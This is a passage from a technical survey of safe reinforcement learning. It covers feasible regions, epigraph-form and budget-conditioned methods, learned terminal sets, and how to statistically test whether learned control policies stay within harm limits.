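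A policy is initially feasible in a state if it meets the training constraint there. It is endlessly feasible if it also meets the constraint in every state that follows. Suppose a half-trained policy always brakes at 0.5 m/s², although the brakes can reach 1 m/s². Starting 10 m from a wall at 4 m/s, it meets the training constraint for the first 4 m. It then breaks the constraint with 6 m left, and later hits the wall.

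This policy needs v² metres to stop, so its endlessly feasible region is v² ≤ y. At 4 m/s, it can stop safely from 16 m or more despite its poor training. Once training has raised its braking to 0.8 m/s², it needs only 10 m. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the real constraint from every state in its own endlessly feasible region. A learner that must be safe during training should therefore estimate this region, and not only the larger set where a better policy would be safe.

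They identify two causes of failure. The policy may be too poor to meet a good training constraint, which more training can fix. Or the constraint may be too weak, in which case even the best policy under it may coast for too long, as with the 2-second planner in the section on feasibility, and more training won't help. The designer can avoid the second problem by choosing a constraint that, whenever the policy meets it at one step, can also be met at the next. The rule v² ≤ 2y has this property, and so does a limit of zero on the exact safety value.

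*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a task policy alongside a safety policy, which keeps the system as far from violations as it can under the worst disturbance. Even before training finishes, the method uses the set of states that the current safety policy can keep safe. Inside this set, the task policy maximizes reward using only controls that the safety value allows. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy. The current set always lies within the largest set that any policy could keep safe, so if the learner computes it exactly, it may omit some states that could be kept safe but won't include any that couldn't.

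Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best ones when there are finitely many states and controls. For larger problems, they replace the exact calculations with neural networks, including one for each kind of adversary and one for the multipliers. The proof doesn't cover the errors these networks introduce.

### The epigraph form

Even with a known safe set, the learner still has to minimize the task cost under a constraint. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a series of unconstrained problems by putting a cap β on the task cost. Let J be the task cost of a policy and G its worst violation. For each β, the inner problem is to find

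W(β) = min over policies of max{G, J − β}.

If W(β) ≤ 0, some policy meets the constraint at a cost of at most β. An outer search then looks for the smallest such β, which is the lowest cost of any safe policy.

The robot in the earlier example has three routes, which take 10, 8 and 2 minutes and give doses of 0, 1 and 2 units. The limit is 1 unit, so G is the dose minus 1. With a time cap of β = 7, the slow route scores max(−1, 3) = 3 and the other two score 1, so W is 1 and the cap is too low. With β = 8, the middle route scores max(0, 0) = 0, so W is 0. The outer search therefore stops at 8 and selects the middle route, which no penalty proportional to the dose could do.

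With a path constraint and a running task cost L(x), W also depends on the state and satisfies

W(x, β) = minᵤ max{g(x), W(x', β − L(x))}.

Task costs reduce the cap during a run, just as harm reduces a safety budget. The policy concentrates on safety while plenty of the cap remains, and shifts to the task when little is left.

So and Fan give two reasons for preferring β to a multiplier λ. When a Lagrangian method tolerates no violations, λ can only rise, because violations are never negative. A large λ makes training unstable, and dividing the objective by 1 + λ to compensate leaves the task cost with almost no weight (1/100 at λ = 99). Changing β shifts one of the terms without rescaling it. An upper limit for β is also easier to estimate, because β has the same units as the task cost.

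Their algorithm solves the inner problem for many caps at once. Each training run starts from a random state and a random β, and a modified version of PPO learns a policy that takes both as inputs. The policy acts at random during training to help it explore. After training, the algorithm keeps only the policy's most likely control in each state and refits W to match. It then finds the smallest feasible β for a sample of states by bisection, and trains another network to predict that β from the state.

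### Results on a hopping robot and a fighter jet

So and Fan tested the method on problems where a system has to reach a goal region and stay there while avoiding unsafe states. Staying is harder than arriving, because a system can pass through the goal region. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot with 12 state variables had to stop with its torso in a narrow strip without tipping over. In the other, a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables had to settle at an altitude of 50 to 150 feet inside a flight corridor.

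Each table cell gives the share of runs that stayed safe, then the share that spent the last 50 steps in the goal region.

| Method | Hopping robot | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0%, 89.3% | 0%, 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 67.6%, 66.1% | 65.7%, 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 3.7%, 8.7% | 0%, 9.2% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 72.4%, 8.7% | 82.7%, 1.2% |
| Epigraph method | 83.3%, 84.3% | 82.3%, 84.3% |

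On the F-16, the Lagrangian method was as safe as the epigraph method but almost never settled at the right altitude. Raising the penalty in plain PPO from 1 to 10 made both tasks less safe, probably because the large costs destabilized training.

The two shares are separate, so they don't show how many runs succeeded in both respects. For the epigraph method on the F-16, at least 66.6% of runs must have done so. From some starting states, there may be no controller that could stay safe, and nobody knows how many of the unsafe runs were avoidable.

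The choice of β strongly affected the results. With a fixed cap of 1.8 on the F-16, the policy was safe in 85.6% of runs but settled in only 2.2%. With a cap of 0, the same policy was safe in 79.2% and settled in 83.7%. According to So and Fan, the small loss of safety compared with the cap of 1.8 comes from errors in the network that predicts β.

### Keeping only the affordable actions

For a limit on accumulated harm, Brahmanage and Kumar replace the worst violation with the least further harm. Let V_C(x) be the lowest expected total harm from state x onwards, and let Q_C(x, u) be the same total when the next action is u. With a remaining budget z, the policy may use only actions with

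Q_C(x, u) ≤ z.

In this approach, called budget-conditioned reachability, the learner estimates V_C and Q_C without considering the reward, then maximizes reward over the remaining actions. It doesn't have to adjust a multiplier.

In a system without randomness, subtracting the actual harm is enough to keep the budget correct. An action that causes harm l and leads to x' has Q_C = l + γV_C(x'). If Q_C ≤ z, rearranging gives

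V_C(x') ≤ (z − l)/γ = z',

so the new budget covers the least harm possible from the new state, and at least one permitted action exists there. By the same argument at each step, the policy never runs out of permitted actions and never exceeds its limit. The filter also excludes nothing useful, because every deterministic policy that meets the limit uses only permitted actions.

In a random system, Q_C contains the average of V_C over the possible next states, and the actual next state may be worse than average. In the example from the section on end-point constraints, a robot with a budget of 1 took a harmless action that led with equal probability to a state needing 0 or a state needing 2. In the second state, no action fitted its budget. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid this problem with a different update:

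z' = V_C(x') + (z − Q_C(x, u))/γ.

The new budget is the minimum the new state requires, plus whatever was spare before the action. In the example, Q_C was 1 and nothing was spare, so the robot now gets a budget of 0 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, which still averages 1. In general, the average of z' over the next states equals (z − l)/γ, the budget that plain subtraction would give, so the total still meets the limit on average.

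The starting budget follows the same principle. If half the runs start in a state that needs at least 1 unit and half in one that needs at least 3, the average minimum is 2, so an average limit of 3 leaves 1 unit spare. Adding that unit to each minimum gives starting budgets of 2 and 4. The method requires the limit to be at least as high as the average minimum.

This z no longer measures how much of a fixed limit the run has left. A robot that has bad luck receives a larger budget, so the update suits a cap on expected harm but not a cap that must hold in every run. The update can also be stricter than the cap on expected harm requires, because it gives every outcome the same spare amount. A policy that used none of that amount after good luck and twice that amount after bad luck could meet the same average, but the filter would block it.

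Brahmanage and Kumar extend the method to several budgets by keeping the actions that satisfy each limit separately. This can fail, as it does for the robot with two routes in the section on feasibility, which could meet its fuel cap or its dose cap but not both. Its starting state passes both tests because each test covers only one cap. To rule out such states, the learner would have to estimate which combinations of fuel and dose are achievable together.

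### Learning from a log

Brahmanage and Kumar train only on recorded transitions, without acting in the environment. They first estimate V_C and Q_C from the recorded data. They then attach a random budget of at least Q_C(x, u) to each transition, calculate the next budget and train an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the enlarged data. Every recorded transition is feasible under some budget, so they don't have to discard any.

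Fitting the cost estimate V_C only to logged actions avoids guessing the costs of actions that the log doesn't contain. The fit gives more weight to actions with low costs, and a setting τ between 0 and 0.5 controls how much more. If half the logged actions in a state cost 2 and half cost 10, the estimate is 6 with τ = 0.5, 4.4 with τ = 0.3 and 3.6 with τ = 0.2. A lower τ brings the estimate closer to the true minimum of 2 and so makes more actions permissible.

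The method's average cost was within the limit on all 38 standard tasks with simulated robots and cars, and it had the highest reward among the safe methods on 16. Training took a few minutes, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. In a small grid world with known probabilities, it matched the best possible policy when there was little randomness and got slightly less reward when there was more.

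The average cost can be within the limit even when many runs exceed it. In one task, where a robot has to press buttons, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that large means some results were well above the limit.

The results also depended on τ. Brahmanage and Kumar tried values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on eight tasks, and no single value kept the average cost within the limit on all of them. In a task where a ball must run along a track, changing τ from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the cost from 0.07 times the limit to 3.09 times. Stopping training of the cost estimate early had much less effect. A designer with only logged data would find it hard to choose τ, because its effect shows up when the policy runs.

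### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, covering about 125,000 trips by tankers and cargo ships. The policy earned a reward for reaching its destination and incurred a cost of 1 for each step within 555 m of another ship. They tested it in the most crowded fifth of the recorded situations, with the other ships repeating their historical routes.

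The table compares it with the recorded captains and three earlier methods. CAPS switches between several policies according to the remaining budget, while LSPC and CCAC use generative models of the logged behaviour.

| Controller | Time close to another ship | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
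| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

The new method completed the most trips of the learned policies and stayed closest to the captains' routes. The methods that kept further from other ships often did so because they didn't complete the trip. CCAC's average speed was 21 m/s, which is implausible for a tanker.

The policy improved on the captains by only four percentage points, with a variation of about three, and it failed to arrive in 12% of trips. The other ships also couldn't react to it, whereas a real ship might have moved out of its way or turned towards it.

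### Terminal sets from past runs

Model predictive control can also learn its safe set. Every plan must end in a set from which the system can stay safe (see the section on feasibility). The designer can build such a set from earlier runs that satisfied the constraints and finished at rest. If the system responds exactly as it did before, repeating the recorded controls from any state in such a run takes it through the same safe states, so the recorded states form a control invariant set. The planner can look for plans that join an old run and do better on the task objective, and each successful new run adds more states to the set.

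When the limit is on total harm over a run, the record also has to include the harm that followed each state. Suppose a robot once passed through a doorway and received 4 more units of radiation before it finished. A new plan may end at the doorway if the robot will arrive with at least 4 units of its radiation allowance left. If a later run adds only 3 units after the doorway, the requirement drops to 3. The recorded harm can be higher than the least possible harm but never lower, so in a system without disturbances this error makes the controller too cautious rather than unsafe.

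A planner will rarely reach a recorded state exactly. With linear dynamics and convex constraints, it can also use states between the recorded ones, because averaging the controls of two safe runs gives another safe run. This fails when, for example, one run passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, since their average goes through the obstacle.

If the model is uncertain, the terminal set has to work for every model that fits the data. For a car whose brakes can slow it at between 0.5 and 1 m/s², the safe rule is v² ≤ y. If measurements raise the lower bound to 0.75, the rule becomes v² ≤ 1.5y, and plans that end in the old set also end in the new one. But if the designer later learns that wet brakes can slow the car at only 0.4, a previously acceptable plan may no longer end safely.

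In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues combine reachability analysis with approximate knowledge of the dynamics in a framework that can work with any learning algorithm. The learner can improve its task policy, but its safety depends on how well the approximate model describes the real system.

### Errors at the edge

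A learned safe set loses its guarantee if it includes even one unsafe state that the policy can reach. Suppose the car's estimated safety value is too low by 0.5 m. The car then accepts a speed of 4 m/s at 7.5 m from the wall, although it needs 8 m to stop, and it hits the wall at 1 m/s under full braking. If the designer knew that the error never exceeded 0.5 m, requiring an estimate of −0.5 m or less would restore the guarantee.

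Logged data seldom establish such a bound, because careful drivers brake early and leave few records near the edge of the feasible set. The optimal policy often reaches that edge, since a constraint that affects the plan is usually met with no margin. In the earlier example of the car with a 2-second horizon, the optimal plan ended on the edge of its terminal set. A policy trained for reward can therefore spend much of its time where the estimate is based on the least data.

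A policy that maximizes reward also tends to choose actions that the estimate wrongly labels as safe. Suppose a state has ten unsafe actions, all more rewarding than the safe ones, and each has an independent 5% probability of being labelled safe. The probability that at least one is labelled safe is then about 40%, and in that case the policy will choose an unsafe action.

The kind of harm matters because some harms rarely appear in recorded data. In the crowded situations that Brahmanage and Kumar used for testing, the recorded ships spent 30% of their time close to another ship, so the log probably contained plenty of examples of what the learner was trying to limit. If the learner had been limiting collisions instead, the log would have contained very few examples, and the edge of the learned set would have been mostly guesswork.

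Checking the network mathematically after training could replace the missing data, at least when a model of the dynamics is available. Yang and colleagues note that learned reachability values often lack formal guarantees, and that methods which add verification again tend to be limited in the size of system they can handle. They regard the problem as open.

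## Testing whether a learned policy keeps the constraint

Few learned policies come with a proof that they stay within their limit, so people deciding whether to accept one rely mainly on test runs. The tester switches learning off, runs the policy many times and records the total harm of each run.

### Matching the statistic to the limit

Suppose the limit is 40 units of harm. A policy causes 20 units in 90 test runs and 200 units in the other 10. Its average is 38, which is under the limit, but one run in ten reaches five times the limit. Whether the policy passes depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to each run.

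| The limit of 40 applies to | Statistic to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the average over runs | mean, with its margin of error | 38 ± 11, undecided |
| at least 99% of runs | share of runs above 40 | 10%, reject |
| the average of the worst tenth of runs | mean of the ten worst runs | 200, reject |
| every run | any run above 40 | ten runs, reject |

These runs don't even establish that the policy meets a limit on average harm. Harm varies so much between runs that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 49. If the true average is 38, the tester needs about 2,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that it is below 40.

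The margin of error is also misleading if the sample misses a rare disaster. Suppose a policy causes 20 units in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 50,000 units in the remaining run. Its true average is about 70 units per run, but there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs would all cause exactly 20.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, report the average cost of the worst tenth of runs (the conditional value at risk at 10%). They tested five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. On one task, the policies trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, but their worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Despite the paper's title, this was the only one of the nine reported combinations of method and task with an average within the budget. The other eight exceeded it on both measures.

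Since costs can't be negative, the worst tenth of runs can average at most ten times the overall mean. In a task where a robot pushes an object, one method had a mean cost of about 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204, so nearly all the cost came from a tenth of the runs. By the same bound, a sample mean of 2.5 or less keeps the worst-tenth average within 25. But a policy whose worst-tenth average is within the limit can still exceed the limit in some runs. For example, if nine of the ten worst runs each have a cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 150, their average is 24.

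### How much clean runs prove

If a policy exceeds its limit with probability p in each run, the probability that n independent runs all stay within the limit is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs do so, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a policy completes n test runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the rate could therefore still be 3%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 violation in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 47,000 runs.

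The runs must be independent and resemble actual use. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, 100 runs from the same start will be identical and count as only one. If the deployed policy will sample its actions at random, the tests must sample them too, because a version that always takes the most likely action may behave differently.

The bound also fails if the designer uses the test to choose the policy. Suppose training saves 20 versions of a policy, each of which exceeds the limit in 3% of runs. The chance that at least one of them completes 100 runs without a violation is about 62%. The chosen version therefore needs a new set of test runs.

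Testing rare conditions separately can save many runs. Suppose a strong gust occurs in 1 run out of 1,000. If the tester adds a gust to 300 runs and none violates the constraint, the violation rate in gusty runs is at most about 1%, so gusts account for at most about 1 violation in 100,000 runs. The tester needs to know how often gusts occur to calculate this, and calm runs still need their own test.

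Test runs cannot prove that a policy keeps its constraint with probability 1, however many runs pass without a violation. A policy that exceeds its limit once in a million runs has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 runs. Sootla and colleagues describe policies as safe with probability 1 because none of their test runs crossed the threshold, but 100 runs per policy without a violation only support an upper bound of 3% on the probability of a violation. Proving the stronger claim requires an argument about the system, for example that the controller blocks every action that could overspend the budget. One violation in testing is enough to refute the claim, provided that the run started from a feasible state.

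### One policy or a training method

Researchers usually train several policies with the same method, each from a different random seed, and pool their test runs. If five policies each complete 100 clean runs, the pooled 500 runs give a bound of 0.6% on the policies' average violation rate. Four of them could be perfect while the fifth violates the constraint in 3% of runs, so someone who deploys a single policy can rely only on that policy's 100 runs.

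Five policies trained with different seeds give a sample of five for judging new policies trained with the same method, however many test runs each policy completed. Even if all five are safe, up to 45% of future training runs could produce an unsafe policy, at the same 95% confidence. With three seeds, the figure is 63%.

Averaging over seeds can hide a bad policy. Tetteh and Fleming trained five policies for a simulated two-legged walker. The policies' worst-tenth costs averaged 10.7, within the budget of 25, but one policy's worst-tenth cost was 28.3. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if every seed passes, so they did not count this result as safe.

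To measure how much the number of seeds matters, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks in *CRAX*, a simulated robotics benchmark. The margin of error in the final results was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, it was smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three policies happened to perform alike. Close agreement among a few seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

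### Acceptance checks from the exact solutions

Counting violations shows how often a policy fails, but usually not why. A tester can use the classical solutions to predict how a correct policy should respond to a change. For the moving point with an energy budget, the fastest safe speed is min(1, z/|x|), so the tester can check a learned policy against this formula.

The tester should vary the start and the budget together, and include feasible states with little budget to spare. A policy tested only from similar starts can do well without using its budget input, as the pendulum swing-up showed. A fixed layout can have a similar effect. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard in one place in their Safety Gym tests, and only a few runs exceeded the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried the same approach with a new layout in every run, and none of their four settings brought the worst-tenth cost within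 the budget. The studies differed in other ways, and Tetteh and Fleming trained only one policy per setting, so the layout may explain only part of the difference.

Performance should also improve as the budget grows. From x = 2, the moving point's least time is 8 with a budget of 0.5, 4 with a budget of 1 and 2.67 with a budget of 1.5, so each extra half unit saves less time than the one before. Tomilin and colleagues found the same pattern with Lagrangian PPO, where lowering the cap from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained.

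If changing the budget has no effect, it may be too loose to matter. Training a policy without the constraint can show whether it is. On two of the easiest CRAX tasks, unconstrained PPO already stayed within the budget, so a safe policy on those tasks is no evidence that its safety method works.

A tester can check whether a policy uses its budget input by changing only that input while holding the physical state fixed. At x = 2, the moving point's speed should be 1 with a budget of 2, 0.5 with a budget of 1 and 0.25 with a budget of 0.5. A policy that moves at 0.5 in all three cases is ignoring its budget. The check only works where the budget should affect the speed. At x = 2, for example, budgets of 2 and 3 should give the same speed. A policy that moves at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the three cases does react to its budget, but it would still exceed its budget when given 1 or 0.5.

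This check could help explain why Sauté PPO did poorly in CRAX, where its average cost was within the cap in only a quarter of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. On most of the easiest tasks, it behaved much like PPO without a constraint. The policies' actions may have depended too weakly on the budget, or not at all.

Disturbing the system during a run tests whether the policy can recover. After the gust in the earlier example, the moving point's speed should fall from 0.5 to 1/3. The tester can also leave the point at x = 1 and cut its budget from 0.5 to 0.25, which should halve its speed. A large disturbance can make a violation unavoidable, so the tester should compare the policy's result with the best result still possible after the disturbance.

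Comparing a policy with an exact solution can also help reveal software errors. From x = 2 with a budget of 1, the least possible time is 4. A policy that arrives in 4.2 within the budget is 5% slower than the optimum. If a policy arrives in 3.8, either it exceeded the budget or the simulator or budget calculation is wrong. Brahmanage and Kumar made this kind of comparison in a grid world small enough to solve exactly. They had no optimum to compare with when the agent's movements were so unreliable that no policy could meet the budget.

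### Infeasible starts

A starting state is infeasible if no policy could meet the limit from it, so a violation from there doesn't show a flaw in the policy. Suppose a policy exceeds its limit from 15 of 100 starting states, and 10 of those 15 are infeasible. The policy then failed from 5 of the 90 feasible states, or 5.6%. The tester should report both this rate and the overall 15%, because people exposed to the system still face the overall rate.

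*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that if hazards block every path, the highest possible rate of reaching the goal safely is zero. A lower success rate in one layout than in another may therefore reflect a harder problem rather than a worse policy.

The tester of a large system may not know which starts are feasible. In a system without randomness, one safe run by any controller proves that its start was feasible. But if every known controller fails from a particular start, a better one might still succeed. The tester should label such starts as unresolved and not excuse the policy for failing there.

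This uncertainty affects Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results. As they strengthened the penalties, the policies' returns fell to almost zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. If a robot can stand still in these layouts without harm, then a policy with zero return and zero cost was possible, which would suggest that training failed to find it. Tetteh and Fleming say that their results don't isolate the cause.

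### Violations during training

A test of the final policy doesn't measure the harm done while training it. If training took place on a real system, the designer should report that harm separately and include every abandoned attempt. For example, if the designer tried ten settings and kept one, the report should cover the harm from all ten.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training runs that exceeded the limit and the average excess in those runs. Both numbers are necessary because exceeding the limit by 1 unit in 10% of runs is very different from exceeding it by 500 units in 1%.

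Other training measures use averages, which can hide violations. *CSPO* (2026) counts a violation only when the average cost of a whole training epoch exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 40, and an epoch has 19 runs that each cost 20 and one that costs 200. The average is 29, so the epoch counts as safe. The count also omits the first 30% of training, when the policy has had the least time to learn what to avoid.

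Tomilin and colleagues measure how far the average cost exceeds the cap throughout training. On a task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit, three of the four methods they compared exceeded the cap during training, one of them by an average of more than the cap itself. All four were within the cap at the end of training.

### What published evaluations report

Most benchmarks still measure safety by average cost. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) instead counts the test runs that violate a path constraint at least once. The table compares this evaluation with four others.

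| Evaluation | Test runs | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sootla and colleagues | 100 per policy, five seeds | spread of costs across runs |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | 20 at each of three limits, three seeds | average cost divided by the limit |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 128 per policy, ten seeds | average cost |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 100 per policy, mostly three seeds | average cost of the worst tenth |
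| *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* | 100 | share of runs with any violation |

Researchers often measure average cost so they can compare their results with earlier ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains its policy with estimates of which states are safe, but tests only the average cost, following the standard benchmark. The paper states that its results therefore don't show whether the policy satisfies the constraint in every state.

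Averaging over several limits loses more information. Brahmanage and Kumar follow the benchmark's practice of averaging results at three limits into one figure for each task. If a policy's average cost is 1.5 times the tightest limit and 0.7 and 0.5 times the other two, the combined figure is 0.9, so the policy counts as safe even though it failed at the tightest limit. Each policy also gets only 20 runs at each limit, so even if none of them violated the limit, the true violation rate could still be 14%.

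Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that each of their estimates of the worst-tenth average depends on only ten runs, so it can easily miss a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs.

Some evaluations measure something other than the constraint itself. Tomashevskiy tested his runtime filter at four levels of changing traffic, which is a useful check under disturbed conditions. He reports collisions, near-misses and distances, but not how often the accumulated cost exceeded the budget the filter is meant to enforce. He also averages his results over multiple runs without stating how many, so a reader can't calculate a bound on the collision rate.

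Authors could avoid many of these problems by publishing the starting state, the budget and the total cost of every test run. A policy tested on 128 runs would need a table of 128 rows. Readers could then calculate whichever statistic matches their limit.
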